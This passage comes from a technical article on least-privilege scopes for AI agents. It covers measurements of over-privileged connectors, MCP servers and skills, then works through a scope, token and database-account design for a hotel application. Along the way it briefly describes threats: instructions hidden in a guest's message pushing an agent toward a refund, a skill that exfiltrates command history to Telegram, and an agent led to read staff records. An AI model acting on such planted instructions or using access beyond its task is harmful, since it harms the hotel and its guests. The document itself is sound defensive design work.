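The mismatch in Gmail has therefore probably shrunk, but only because the connector gained tools that use permissions it already had. By either measure, permission to send email stops being excess once the connector has a tool that sends email and people use it. Yet a confused or hijacked agent can do more damage with the new connector than with the old one. Claude's connectors may have changed too, so the audit is best read as a description of late 2025.

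Organizations can narrow this access. OpenAI says that ChatGPT requests only the scopes that the enabled actions need, and that workspace administrators can disable actions. Approval settings control how ChatGPT uses an app but don't change the access granted at the other service, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Even if a user tells ChatGPT to ask before sending email, the token still allows email to be sent without approval. That would matter if somebody stole the token, as happened to Drift's customers.

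### MCP servers

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early measurement of MCP servers. Li, Li and colleagues searched the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from a public directory for calls to sensitive system functions. They found network calls in 1,438 applications (56%), calls that control processes or system settings in 1,237 (48%), file calls in 613 (24%) and direct memory calls in 25 (1%).

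Li and colleagues describe these as threats, but the counts don't measure how much of the access was excessive. A server that fetches weather forecasts, for example, has to use the network. The counts do show how much a typical server can do on its user's machine, since MCP servers usually run with few barriers between them and the rest of the system. Li and colleagues also warn that unpopular servers are riskier, because those with ten or fewer stars on GitHub accounted for 1,837 of the calls. That figure is a total, not a rate per server, so it could be high just because most servers in the directory have few stars.

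Two studies examined servers that anyone can reach over the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth, though some of those used a fixed token or key instead.

A server that doesn't identify its callers can't give them different permissions, so scopes are no use there. This is harmless if the server only searches public documentation. However, *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 shell-command tools that required no authentication, across a pool of 640 servers. Anyone who can reach a server with one of these tools can run commands on it without going through an agent.

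### Agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. It runs with whatever access the agent's session already has. Two studies that drew on the same two marketplaces in 2026 reached very different figures because they measured different things.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills do more than the user requested. Their software used a language model to flag actions that didn't clearly fit a skill's stated purpose, then wrote user requests that should trigger each flagged action. It ran the skill on each request with and without the action. The action counted as over-privileged if the request hadn't authorized it or if the task succeeded without it. This test is stricter than comparing a skill with its declared function, because an action such as sending a report to a colleague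 may be fine for one request and excessive for another.

Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) failed this test. One was meant to chart the user's work sessions, but it also told the agent to collect and send out command history and network settings, and to send the report to an account on the messaging service Telegram. The researchers checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that about 94% of all flagged skills really were over-privileged. Of 16,743 test requests, 7,033 (42%) triggered an excessive action. This is not the rate in ordinary use, because the software wrote the requests to reach suspicious actions.

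Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills in July and August 2026 to see what they could do, excluding the most popular and the unused ones. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials. Only 5.4% looked malicious or suspicious. Of the 1,621 skills with the most serious access, four in five were not flagged as either, so a marketplace that screens only for malice would let most of them through.

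When the researchers ran the skills in an isolated test environment, they recorded shell use in only 518, or about one in twelve. Most skills ran only once, and a single run covers few of the things a skill can do, so the others may still need a shell. The 518 figure is also doubtful, because when the researchers compared some skills with a control, the test agent used a shell every time, even without the skill. Exactly 518 skills also read environment settings, and exactly 518 were scanned with a different model from the rest, so the number may reflect the test setup for one batch. Three of the paper's five authors, including Pandey, list their affiliation as Metano Labs, which makes the scanner. No outside group has evaluated the scanner.

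Comparing a skill with what its author declares doesn't work well either. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but the list only removes confirmation prompts for those tools, so a skill can still use tools left off it. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header had such a list, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. Phone app developers tend to request too much instead, because a phone blocks whatever an app hasn't requested.

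A skill can be dangerous even if it has no excess permissions. *SkillGuard* (2026) lists the permissions that the instructions in 1,260 skills call for, and rates 53% of those permissions as dangerous. Removing unneeded access would leave all of these dangerous permissions in place.

### Older measurements

Excess permission was common long before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically to test or publish code) were over-privileged. They also cite a vendor analysis, published by Microsoft in 2023, that found cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Rijo gives a Microsoft figure of under 5%. In 2016, researchers found that many applications for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, were over-privileged because its permission groups were coarse.

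These figures are historical and don't describe today's agents. The cloud figure may also overstate the problem, because large cloud platforms have thousands of permissions and even a busy administrator will use a tiny share of them. The SmartThings result is closer to the problem PocketOS had, because the developers of those applications couldn't have requested less access.

### Teleport's survey

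Surveys record what managers say about their systems, which is weaker evidence than an inspection of the systems. The most relevant survey is *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) from Teleport, a company that sells software for controlling access to infrastructure. A market research firm telephoned 205 security leaders and platform engineers for the survey in December 2025. Their organizations had from 500 to more than 10,000 employees, and the respondents were in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

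Seventy percent of respondents to Teleport's survey said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get. Among organizations with over-privileged AI, 76% reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what its task required. Teleport's headline figure of 4.5 is the ratio of these two incident rates.

These percentages are the shares of organizations that had any incident and don't show how many each one had, although Teleport and InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) both describe the result as 4.5 times as many incidents. The percentages also appear to include suspected incidents. Across the whole survey, 35% of organizations had a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one.

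It's also unclear what "over-privileged" meant. For rates of 76% and 17% to average 59%, about 71% of the organizations must have been in the over-privileged group. That nearly matches the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person would, so Teleport probably used that answer to form the groups. But that answer doesn't show whether the AI had more access than its task needed. A backup program has to read every database, though no employee does, and an agent with exactly a receptionist's access has more than it needs to move one booking.

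The gap between the groups is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even though the smaller group had only about 60 organizations. It could still have causes other than access. Companies that use AI heavily probably give it more access, and they also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport's results fit this explanation. Financial companies had an incident rate of 84%, which Teleport attributes to their more advanced adoption of AI. Organizations that felt confident about their AI had a rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest. Pitts (2026) suggests in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, that confident organizations have deployed more complex systems. The same could be true of organizations that grant more access, but the report compares one factor at a time and describes no adjustment for the others.

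The incidents could also have led to the reports of excess access, rather than the reverse. The same person reported both, and a manager who has just investigated an incident is more likely to know that the AI had too much access than one who has never had to check and may assume that its access is appropriate.

Pitts nevertheless writes that least privilege "can reduce" incident rates, and the headline of Teleport's press release (2026) says that over-privileged systems "drive" them. That may well be true, since a narrower token prevents some harm, but the survey can't show how much. A better test would take a group of AI systems doing similar work, narrow access for a randomly chosen subset, and compare confirmed incidents in that subset and the rest over the following months.

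## Designing an application with domain-level scopes from the start

So far, the hotel application's permissions have formed a grid of five domains, four operations and two environments. The grid was enough for counting excess permissions, but a developer building the application for agents should depart from it in several places.

### Drawing the domains

A domain should hold data that changes together, and a mistake in one domain should do no damage in another. Moving a booking changes its dates, room and price at once, so these belong in one domain; otherwise an agent would need several scopes for one ordinary action. Card details belong in a separate domain because they rarely change when a booking does, and leaking them does a different kind of harm from double-booking a room.

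Existing hotel software products divide permissions differently. In Beds24's *Scopes*, the `bookings` scope covers basic facts such as check-in dates, while reading the guest's name requires `bookings-personal` and reading the invoice requires `bookings-financial`. 3RPMS's *General API Integration Knowledge Base* describes API keys with read-only or write access and lists no way to limit them by domain.

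The two aims sometimes conflict. Changing a booking's dates can change what the guest owes, which is a reason to put bookings and payments in one scope, but a refund to the wrong card is a payments problem. It's usually better to divide scopes by the damage their misuse could cause and let the server handle changes that affect both. Here the server recalculates the price from the hotel's rates whenever the dates change, and callers can't set it, so an agent with permission to update bookings can't lower the price of a suite to $1.

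The staff domain needs splitting too, so that an agent allowed to correct a phone number can't also change roles. The design moves roles, tokens and invitations into a sixth domain called access.

### From operations to scopes

Next, the developer lists what callers do in each domain. Deletion, bulk export and permission management should have separate scopes. Deletion can destroy data, bulk export can leak thousands of records that are harmless to look up individually, and permission management can let an agent gain more authority. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends requiring an extra approval for these three operations. Adyen, a payment company, excludes handling raw card data and managing payment links from one broad payments scope, so developers have to request permission for them separately.

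| Domain | Ordinary scopes | Scopes to grant separately |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations | read, create, update | cancel, delete, export |
| Payments | read, create | refund, export |
| Guests | read, create, update | delete, export |
| Rooms | read, create, update | delete |
| Staff | read, create, update | delete, export |
| Access | none | manage |

This makes 25 scopes. Payments has no update or delete scope, because accountants correct a payment by adding another record. Cancelling a booking may return money, so `reservations:update` must not let a caller change a booking's status to "cancelled". The read scopes also need an hourly limit on how many records each caller can fetch, or an agent could reproduce an export by reading page by page.

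A name such as `reservations:update` gives the domain and then the operation. Apaleo's *Scopes and permissions* uses the same pattern for another hotel system, as in `reservations.read`. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against catch-all scopes such as `*` or `full-access`, and against changing a scope's meaning without a new version. If the hotel application later lets callers transfer a booking to another guest, that operation should get a new scope, because nobody who had already granted `reservations:update` agreed to transfers.

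The hotel and the environment should be separate fields in the grant (the record of what someone has approved), not part of the scope's name. For a chain of 12 hotels with two environments, putting both in the name would turn 25 scopes into 25 × 12 × 2 = 600. With separate fields, the person creating a grant chooses from 25 scopes, 12 hotels and two environments. commercetools, which makes software for online shops, takes a middle approach by putting a placeholder for the project in the scope's name, as in `view_sessions:{projectKey}`.

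A grant should list its hotels explicitly. According to Apaleo's *Review the consent screen*, the option "All properties" covers both current and future properties. That suits a chain whose accounting software needs access to every new hotel, but it also lets an agent's access grow without anyone deciding to expand it.

The environment limit is most reliable when staging and production have separate databases and token-signing keys. A production server then rejects a staging token as invalid before checking its scopes.

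### Checking every request

The server needs one table that gives the required scope for each operation, and one function that runs before any operation does. In Python, the core might look like this:

```python
REQUIRED_SCOPE = {
    ("GET",   "/reservations/{id}"):        "reservations:read",
    ("PATCH", "/reservations/{id}"):        "reservations:update",
    ("POST",  "/reservations/{id}/cancel"): "reservations:cancel",
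    ("POST",  "/payments/{id}/refund"):     "payments:refund",
}

def authorize(operation, token, hotel_id):
    scope = REQUIRED_SCOPE.get(operation)
    allowed = (
        scope is not None
        and token.environment == SERVER_ENVIRONMENT
        and hotel_id in token.hotels
        and scope in token.scopes
        and current_role(token.user).allows(scope, hotel_id)
    )
    if not allowed:
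        raise Forbidden(scope)
```

If a developer adds an operation but forgets to list it, `scope` is `None` and the server refuses every call to that operation, which is a fail-safe default. The function assumes the server has already checked the token's signature and expiry.

The `hotel_id` must come from the stored booking, not from the request. Otherwise a caller could send its own hotel's ID with another hotel's booking number, and the check would pass.

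The last condition checks the user's current permissions, because a receptionist who changed jobs ten minutes ago may still have a valid token. *Security Best Practices* calls it a mistake to rely on a token's scopes without further authorization logic on the server.

Developers who write agents also need to know which scope each operation requires. Apaleo's *Booking API* lists the scope in the operation's description, for example `authorizations.manage` for creating a link to a payment form. Generating such descriptions from the table that the server enforces would keep them consistent with it.

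### A database account for each domain

Someone will eventually write a faulty check, such as one that lets the booking search return payment records. With a separate account for each domain, the database refuses that query even though the application allowed it. The reservations code would connect as `reservations_app`, with these rights:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE ON reservations TO reservations_app;
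GRANT SELECT ON rooms TO reservations_app;
```

This account can't read payments, delete a booking or drop a table. Deletions and schema changes run under other accounts that ordinary requests never use. An account with only `SELECT` rights would have prevented the deletion in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

Six domain accounts and a few special ones are far less work than an account for every user. However, a report that combines bookings and payments needs its own read-only account, and one database transaction can't easily span two accounts.

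The protection also fails if a single program holds all the database passwords and an attacker can run code inside it, because the attacker can then use them all. Running each domain as a separate program would prevent this but give the developer more to maintain. For a small hotel application, separating payments and access from the rest is probably enough.

### Issuing a token to an agent

Each agent needs its own identity, as Microsoft recommends. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* distinguishes the agent from the service account it runs under, the individual call, and the user it is helping. Broad limits belong on the service account and narrow ones on the call. AWS recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, plus a limit on the agent's permissions that still applies if somebody edits the agent's own policy.

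Suppose a receptionist, Ana, uses an agent to answer guests' messages. Let U be the set of permissions Ana has and G the set in the agent's grant. The token should carry

T = U ∩ G.

Suppose a user, Ana, can read, create, update and cancel bookings, read rooms and payments, and read and update guest records. The grant for the agent acting on her behalf covers reading, updating and cancelling bookings, reading rooms and, because a developer copied it from a manager's agent, issuing refunds. The agent's token includes the first four permissions but not refunds, since Ana can't issue them. It doesn't include access to guest records either, because the grant doesn't cover them. An agent that runs at night without a user is limited only by its own grant, so that grant has to be narrow.

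Apaleo is stricter about such mismatches. Its *OAuth 2.0* rules for the recommended type of client let a user complete the grant only if their role and hotels cover everything the application requests. A mistake in copied settings therefore shows up immediately. If the application instead receives only the requested permissions that the user also holds, the agent keeps working, but the mistake stays hidden until a refund fails. A good compromise is to grant this overlap and show the user what it leaves out.

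The service can store permissions in the token or on the server. In Apaleo's *OAuth 2.0* documentation, an example token lists its scopes and expires after an hour. Tokens for the recommended clients contain only a marker, `identity:permissions`, and Apaleo stores the actual permissions on the server. This requires a lookup on each request, but it lets the service withdraw a permission before the token expires.

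An agent's permissions can also be narrowed to the current step of its task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a design in which one component plans the work before reading any outside text and a second carries it out, receiving only the tool for the current step. In the paper's example, the second component can't send email while it calculates a total. These limits apply inside the agent software. The hotel could enforce similar limits at the server by issuing a read-only token first and a token for updating bookings only when the plan reaches that step.

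### What the OAuth standards add

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) already defines how a program requests scopes and how a server grants them. The program sends a list separated by spaces, such as `reservations:read rooms:read`. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, may grant fewer scopes than requested, but it must then tell the program which ones it granted.

If the program requests no scope, the server either refuses the request or applies a default. The default matters because a hurried developer will often leave the scope out. At commercetools, leaving it out produces a token with every scope the client has. The hotel application should refuse the request instead. Cloudflare now lets applications mark some scopes as optional, so a user can approve part of a request.

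Plain scopes are awkward for limits such as "this booking" or "up to 45 euros". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, therefore define a structured field called `authorization_details`. Each entry has a type and can specify actions, kinds of data, a particular resource and extra limits such as an amount. For the guest who wants to arrive on Saturday, the agent could request:

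```json
[
  {"type": "hotel", "actions": ["read", "update"],
   "datatypes": ["reservations"], "identifier": "booking-4127"},
  {"type": "hotel", "actions": ["read"],
   "datatypes": ["rooms"], "identifier": "harbour-hotel"}
]
```

The entries are separate because each one grants every combination of the values it lists. Merging them into one entry with read and update for reservations and rooms would grant four permissions instead of three, and the agent could update rooms.

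An authorization server that supports the `authorization_details` parameter must reject types and fields it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored. But a server that doesn't support the parameter will ignore it entirely, because OAuth 2.0 requires authorization servers to ignore unknown parameters. The program could then receive a token with a broad default scope, so the program should check that the response repeats the details it requested.

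The standard lets each service define what its types mean, so general-purpose agent software can't work out what to request. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a way for services to publish their types and report which details were missing from a refused request. Until something like this is widely used, ordinary scopes are the better choice for a service that unfamiliar agents will call, and structured requests are better for software that the hotel's own developers write.

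Another problem arises when a request passes through several services. Suppose the hotel's MCP server is separate from the booking application. MCP forbids servers from forwarding tokens they receive to other services, so this server needs its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how to get one. The MCP server sends Ana's token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and requests a narrower token for the booking application. In the paper's example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

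The new token can identify both the user and, in a field called `act`, the program acting for that user. The booking application's log then shows that Ana's agent moved the booking. Without this field, the agent's actions may be indistinguishable from Ana's. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that services still record these relationships inconsistently.

An exchange doesn't cancel the original token, so the hotel still has to keep that token where the agent can't read it.

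### Requesting more scope during a task

An agent may find out partway through a task that it needs another permission. The Model Context Protocol authorization specification of July 2026 describes how to request one. At the hotel, the steps would be:

1. The agent software connects without a token, and the server responds with the scopes it should request, `reservations:read rooms:read`.
2. Ana approves these, and the software receives a token.
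3. The agent tries to move the booking. The server refuses and names `reservations:update` as the missing scope.
4. The software requests a new token with all three scopes.
5. Ana approves, and the software tries the change again.

When the server refuses an operation, it should name every scope the operation needs, so that Ana doesn't have to approve them one at a time. The software should also limit its retries.

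If the server's first response names no scopes, the software requests everything in a published list called `scopes_supported`. Under the specification, this list is meant to hold only the scopes that basic use requires. A developer who takes the name literally and lists all 25 scopes there may cause every new agent to request all of them, including `access:manage`.

The process adds scopes and doesn't drop any afterwards. If an agent starts with the set S₀ and the server later demands C₁ to Cₖ, it ends up with

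S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ.

An agent that runs all day can therefore accumulate most of the scopes its grant allows. Short-lived tokens don't prevent this if each renewal requests all the accumulated scopes again. The hotel can avoid it by starting each guest's conversation with only the two read scopes.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says the July revision mainly clarifies how established authorization concepts apply and introduces no fundamentally new ones. Software support has been uneven, though. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* reports gaps in a trial with an example program from the official TypeScript development kit. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a report from February 2026, before the July specification, a Cursor user had to log out completely to approve an extra scope. Developers whose users meet this problem will be tempted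 to request every scope at the start, so they should test the process of approving extra scopes with the agent software their customers use.

### Three requests through the finished design

To move booking 4127 to Saturday, the agent reads the booking, checks which rooms are free that day, and sends the new date. The server finds that the operation needs `reservations:update`. It loads the booking to find its hotel, then compares the environment, the hotel, the token's scopes and Ana's current role. They all match, so the reservations code connects with its own database account, recalculates the price, keeps a copy of the old dates and saves the change. The log records Ana, the agent, the scope and the booking.

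**A refund on request.** The same guest adds that the hotel should refund an earlier stay, and the agent calls the refund operation. The token doesn't include `payments:refund`, so the server refuses and names the missing scope. The agent software may ask for it, but Ana's role doesn't include refunds, so Ana can't approve one for the agent either. The agent has to pass the request to a manager. The result would be the same if the instruction had been hidden in the guest's message. If the refund operation's scope check were missing, separate database accounts wouldn't stop the refund, because the operation is part of the payments code and uses the payments account.

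**A cancellation with a refund.** Another guest cancels a paid booking within the free period, which affects both the reservations and payments domains. The design handles this with one operation, covered by `reservations:cancel`, that accepts a booking number but no amount or card. Giving the agent `payments:refund` as well would let it refund any payment in the hotel.

The server marks the booking as "cancelling" and works out the refund from the hotel's policy. The reservations code can't write to the payments tables, so it exchanges its token for a short-lived one that covers only the refund for this booking. The payments code recalculates the amount, returns it to the card used to pay, and reports back. The server then marks the booking as cancelled. If the connection fails halfway, the software can resend the request with the same unique key, so the server recognizes the repeat and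 doesn't issue a second refund. Apaleo's booking API takes this key in a header with the usual name, `Idempotency-Key`.

Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the cancellation operation has more authority than its caller. It stays safe because the caller can only choose which booking to cancel from those the token covers, although the agent can still choose the wrong guest's stay. Each such operation takes extra work to write, so it makes sense only for combinations that come up often.

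### Actions that can't be undone

Deletion should be reversible for a while, perhaps 30 days. The server marks the record as deleted and hides it, and a scheduled job with its own database account erases it when the period ends. No API token can start that job or shorten the delay. The delay has to apply to every way of deleting a record. Railway, for example, originally had a delay for deletions made in its dashboard but not for those made through its API. Backups need separate storage and a credential that the application doesn't have.

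An undo button can't recall a sent email, an exported guest list or money that has left the hotel's account, so these actions need a delay before they take effect. For example, the server can hold a large refund for an hour, or until somebody approves it.

The approval must come through a channel that the agent can't use. The hotel's agent reads the hotel's inbox, so it could open a confirmation link sent there. A prompt on the manager's phone would avoid this problem. MCP's process for adding scopes can't replace this approval. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the process widens a token without checking how recently a person proved they were present. A separate OAuth standard covers that check, but MCP's authorization specification doesn't include it. Approval requests should also be rare, because people who see too many stop reading them.

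An agent with `reservations:cancel` could cancel every booking in the hotel through individually valid requests, so the server should also cap how many cancellations an agent can make in an hour. A simple cap stops a runaway loop but not a few targeted cancellations. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues identify limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

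Microsoft also advises practising recovery before a real incident, by disabling an agent's identity and reversing unintended changes. A hotel, for example, can't be sure that its undo works until it has restored a cancelled booking.

### The token-creation screen

All these limits depend on what someone selects in the form that creates the token. PocketOS's token came from a form where selecting "No workspace" gave the most access. The hotel application's form should default to the narrowest access: staging, one hotel, read-only, and with an expiry date.

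Most people will choose from presets, so each preset should match a job:

| Preset | Scopes | Plain statement on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | `reservations:read`, `rooms:read` | Can see bookings and rooms. Can't change anything. |
| Manage bookings | The same, plus `reservations:create` and `reservations:update` | Can make and change bookings. Can't cancel them or return money. |
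| Front desk | The same, plus `reservations:cancel` | Can cancel bookings, which may return money to guests. |
| Accounting | `reservations:read`, `payments:read` | Can see bookings and payments. Can't move money. |

None of these presets includes deletion, export or permission management. A custom mode offers those, each with a warning beside it. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) describes a similar page on a site where developers share AI models. That page has presets such as "Read-Only" and "Write", a clear summary of what the token can do, and a custom mode. It also has a "Full Access" preset, which the hotel application should leave out because it's the easiest choice for someone in a hurry.

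Hugging Face also lets a web link open the page with a preset already selected, so an installation guide can link users to the narrow preset they need. A guide could also link to a broad one, through carelessness or malice, so the page has to show the statement before the user confirms, however they reached it.

The statement should describe the worst thing the token allows, in words a hotel manager would use. According to Crane, PocketOS saw no such warning on Railway's form.

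### When scopes multiply

The main objection to this approach is that fine-grained scopes multiply until nobody chooses well among them. Microsoft's developers complain that every new tool adds another scope, another token exchange and another consent path, which becomes unmanageable with hundreds of tools. *Security Best Practices* warns that users turn down requests that list too many scopes. Other users will approve whatever scopes are listed.

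Developers can avoid part of the catalogue's growth by defining scopes around operations on data rather than around tools. For example, a new tool that drafts a welcome letter from a booking needs the existing `reservations:read` scope. The catalogue grows when the application handles a new kind of data or can cause a new kind of harm.

A hierarchy of scopes shortens the list further. The hotel application could offer `reservations:manage`, which includes reading, creating and updating bookings but not cancelling, deleting or exporting them. MCP requires servers to treat a broader scope as including the narrower ones. If a developer later adds an operation to the broader scope, every existing grant silently widens. The application can prevent this by recording the individual scopes in the grant when the user approves it, and using the broader scope only as a shortcut on the approval screen.

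Too few choices can also confuse people. 3RPMS offers only read-only and write access, yet it tells customers to contact support if they don't know which one an integration needs. Hotel managers may find four presets named after jobs easier than two options named after technical operations. The 25 scopes beneath the presets are mainly for developers and the server.

Presets can still grant permissions an agent doesn't need. An agent that only moves bookings, for example, would get `reservations:create` from "Manage bookings". That is acceptable when the extra permission does little harm, which is why cancellation, refunds and deletion should stay out of the general-purpose bundles.

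### Evidence and professional consensus

The advice to check permissions in the server has the strongest support, from both the containment argument and Yu and colleagues' test of fixed rules outside the model. Ma and colleagues' experiment supports limited database accounts, although it didn't test one account per domain. The case for delayed deletion comes from incidents such as PocketOS's, where the mechanism is clear enough that a trial would add little.

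The rest is mostly professional consensus. AWS, Microsoft and the MCP documentation all recommend separate identities, short-lived credentials and narrow starting scopes. AWS rates the risk of ignoring its advice as "High", but none of these sources reports how much the advice reduces incidents, and AWS and Microsoft both sell identity services. The 15-to-60-minute range and the rules for drawing domains are conventions. Two competent developers could divide the hotel application differently without either being wrong.

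Presets and plain statements have the weakest evidence of the main recommendations. Hugging Face announced its presets but did not publish data on whether people then created narrower tokens. The hotel's developers could measure this by recording which presets customers choose and comparing each token's scopes with the operations it is later used for.

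## Adding scopes to an application that already has users

Suppose the hotel application already has hundreds of customers, whose scripts all use tokens with its single "full access" scope. The developers have now designed 25 narrower scopes. If they switched every token to the new scopes at once, some scripts would fail, and nobody could predict which. A retrofit, which adds finer permissions to an application that users and integrations already depend on, therefore has to run old and new tokens side by side for a while.

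The work has eight steps:

1. List every credential, with its owner and purpose.
2. Log which operations each credential calls.
3. Map every operation to a business domain and to the scope it will require.
4. Propose scopes for each credential.
5. Run the new check in a mode that only records what it would refuse.
6. Issue narrow tokens and move the integrations to them.
7. Stop creating broad tokens.
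8. Revoke the broad tokens that remain.

### Finding the credentials and their owners

The developers can list the tokens their server has issued, but not which script uses each token or who maintains it. Request logs can supply some of this information if they record the token used for each call. When GitHub (2025) fully released its fine-grained tokens, it also added a token ID to its audit logs, so an administrator can follow one token's activity across an organization. Without such an ID, six integrations that share a service account look like one caller in the logs.

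Users also forget which applications they have connected through OAuth. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley acknowledge in *Securing non-human identities* that Cloudflare customers had no central place to view these applications until April 2026. Customers can now see which accounts each application can access and with what scopes, and can revoke its access in the same place.

Some tokens will have no known owner. Developers can check the log to see whether anything still uses them, and the network address behind the requests may lead to the right team. If it doesn't, a short, pre-announced suspension is safer than deletion, because the developers can reverse it within minutes if someone complains.

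### Why logs alone give the wrong scopes

One token on the hotel's list, `night-sync`, carries all 40 permissions in the original grid. A former IT manager created it in 2019 to copy each day's bookings into an accounting system. The developers read 90 days of its requests, from September to November, and find three permissions in use, all in production: read reservations, read rooms and read payments.

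A token with only those three permissions would work until January, when the accountants finish their annual review and the same script writes their corrections back to the hotel application as new payment records. Creating those records requires a fourth permission, `payments:create`, so the server would reject the request.

A token built from the log lacks any permission that the script needs during the year but that isn't in the log. It also includes any logged permission that the script doesn't need. Here the only missing permission is `payments:create`, and nothing in the log shows that the script needs it.

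A log that covers w days from a random starting point misses a once-a-year job with probability 1 − w/365, which is about 75% for 90 days. The log can also miss more frequent tasks. If a task comes up at random four times a year on average, the chance that it never happens within the 90 days is e^(−4 × 90/365), or about 37%.

Ninety days is a realistic length for the request log used to draft scopes. AWS offers a tool that drafts a policy from such a log, and AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* gives 90 days as the most it can analyze, a limit that customers can't raise. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a process in which a person can review and customize the draft. The reviewer has to add any permissions that were needed only outside the logged period, such as those for a job that runs every January.

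A longer log would take the hotel's developers little storage, since they need only one row for each token, operation and day. But they would have to wait a year for it to be useful, and that's a long time to leave an agent with an account-wide token. It's quicker to read the script's code, check its schedule, and ask its owner what it does at the end of the month, at the end of the year and after a failure. Recovery work is especially easy to miss, because the log won't show any for a quarter in which nothing failed.

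Once the developers know about the fourth permission, they shouldn't add it to the nightly token, because anyone who stole that token in June could then use it to create payment records. They can instead issue the January job a separate token that expires after a week.

Logs are a poorer guide for agents than for scripts, because an agent's requests depend on what guests ask. The log may also contain requests the agent should never have made. If a hidden instruction led it to read staff records in October, a policy drawn from October's log would allow it to read them again.

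GitLab starts from the intended work instead. In *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens* (2026), a user describes a workflow to GitLab's AI assistant, which suggests permissions for it. A user who remembers the January job can include it in the description. GitLab gives no figures on how often the suggestions are right, so it makes sense to compare them with the log and investigate every difference.

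### Mapping operations to domains

The quickest way to map an API is by the address and method of each request. GitLab's *Fine-grained Personal Access Tokens* originally proposed a list of addresses and methods, so that `GET,POST /projects/278964/issues` would let a token read and create issues in one project but not edit or delete them. Such a list is easy to understand and audit, but it doesn't work for an API like Railway's, where every operation uses the same address and method and only the request body differs.

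An address also doesn't always show everything a request changes. Until April 2024, DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, offered customers only two kinds of token, one that could read everything and one that could read and write everything. It then released custom scopes, which let a customer issue a token with `droplet:create`, which creates virtual servers, but without `tag:create`, which creates labels for organizing them. As DigitalOcean (2025) later explained, the customer could still use that token to create a new tag by including the tag in a request for a new server. DigitalOcean checked the scope for the request's address, but not the scopes for everything the request changed.

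Labels are fairly harmless, but the same mistake could do more damage elsewhere. In the hotel application, a request to create a booking may also create a guest record or take a deposit. The developers therefore have to trace which tables each operation writes to. If an operation also writes to another domain's tables, they can require the scopes for both domains, or treat the side effect as part of the operation and specify exactly what that side effect may do.

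Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a customer can go back to the broad token over one unsupported operation. If the new tokens support 95% of operations and a script uses ten chosen at random, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The true figure is probably higher, because real scripts use common operations more than rare ones, but a few unsupported operations can still keep many broad tokens in use.

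In *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a Railway customer asks whether a project token is enough to change certain service settings. Another customer answers from experience that it isn't, and that the narrowest token that works covers the whole workspace.

GitHub's fine-grained tokens had bigger gaps when they launched in October 2022. They did not work with GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main APIs. Outside collaborators still need a classic token to access an organization's repositories, according to GitHub documentation from 2026. GitLab waited longer, and its tokens covered its whole REST API, the more conventional of its two APIs, when it fully released them on 16 July 2026 (GitLab, 2026). To keep that coverage complete, the plan in GitLab's *Granular permissions for Personal Access Tokens* calls for an automated check that stops developers from adding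 an operation without stating its permission. The hotel's developers should add the same check, or the catalogue will be incomplete as soon as they add another feature.

### Recording refusals before enforcing them

With the mapping done, the server can try out the proposed scopes on real traffic. It keeps applying the old check, runs the new one beside it, and records any disagreement:

```python
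def check_request(operation, token, hotel_id):
    check_old_permissions(operation, token)
    try:
        authorize(operation, token.proposed_grant, hotel_id)
    except Forbidden as refusal:
        record_refusal(token.id, operation, refusal)
        if token.enforce_new_scopes:
            raise
```

`authorize` is the function from the finished design, and `proposed_grant` holds the scopes, hotels and environment that the developers plan to give the token. Because the old check still runs, the trial can't let through anything the server refused before. The last two lines let the developers turn on enforcement for one token at a time, and turn it off again if they made a mistake. New tokens should have enforcement on from the first day.

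Someone then has to find the cause of each recorded refusal. The proposed scopes may lack something the integration needs, the mapping may be wrong, or the caller may be doing something it shouldn't. Adding the permission is the right fix only in the first case. AWS says a common mistake with agents is to widen access after an error without checking whether the request was legitimate, and that the extra permissions stay. Like the log, the trial misses any job that doesn't run while it is recording, so a month in spring won't include the January job.

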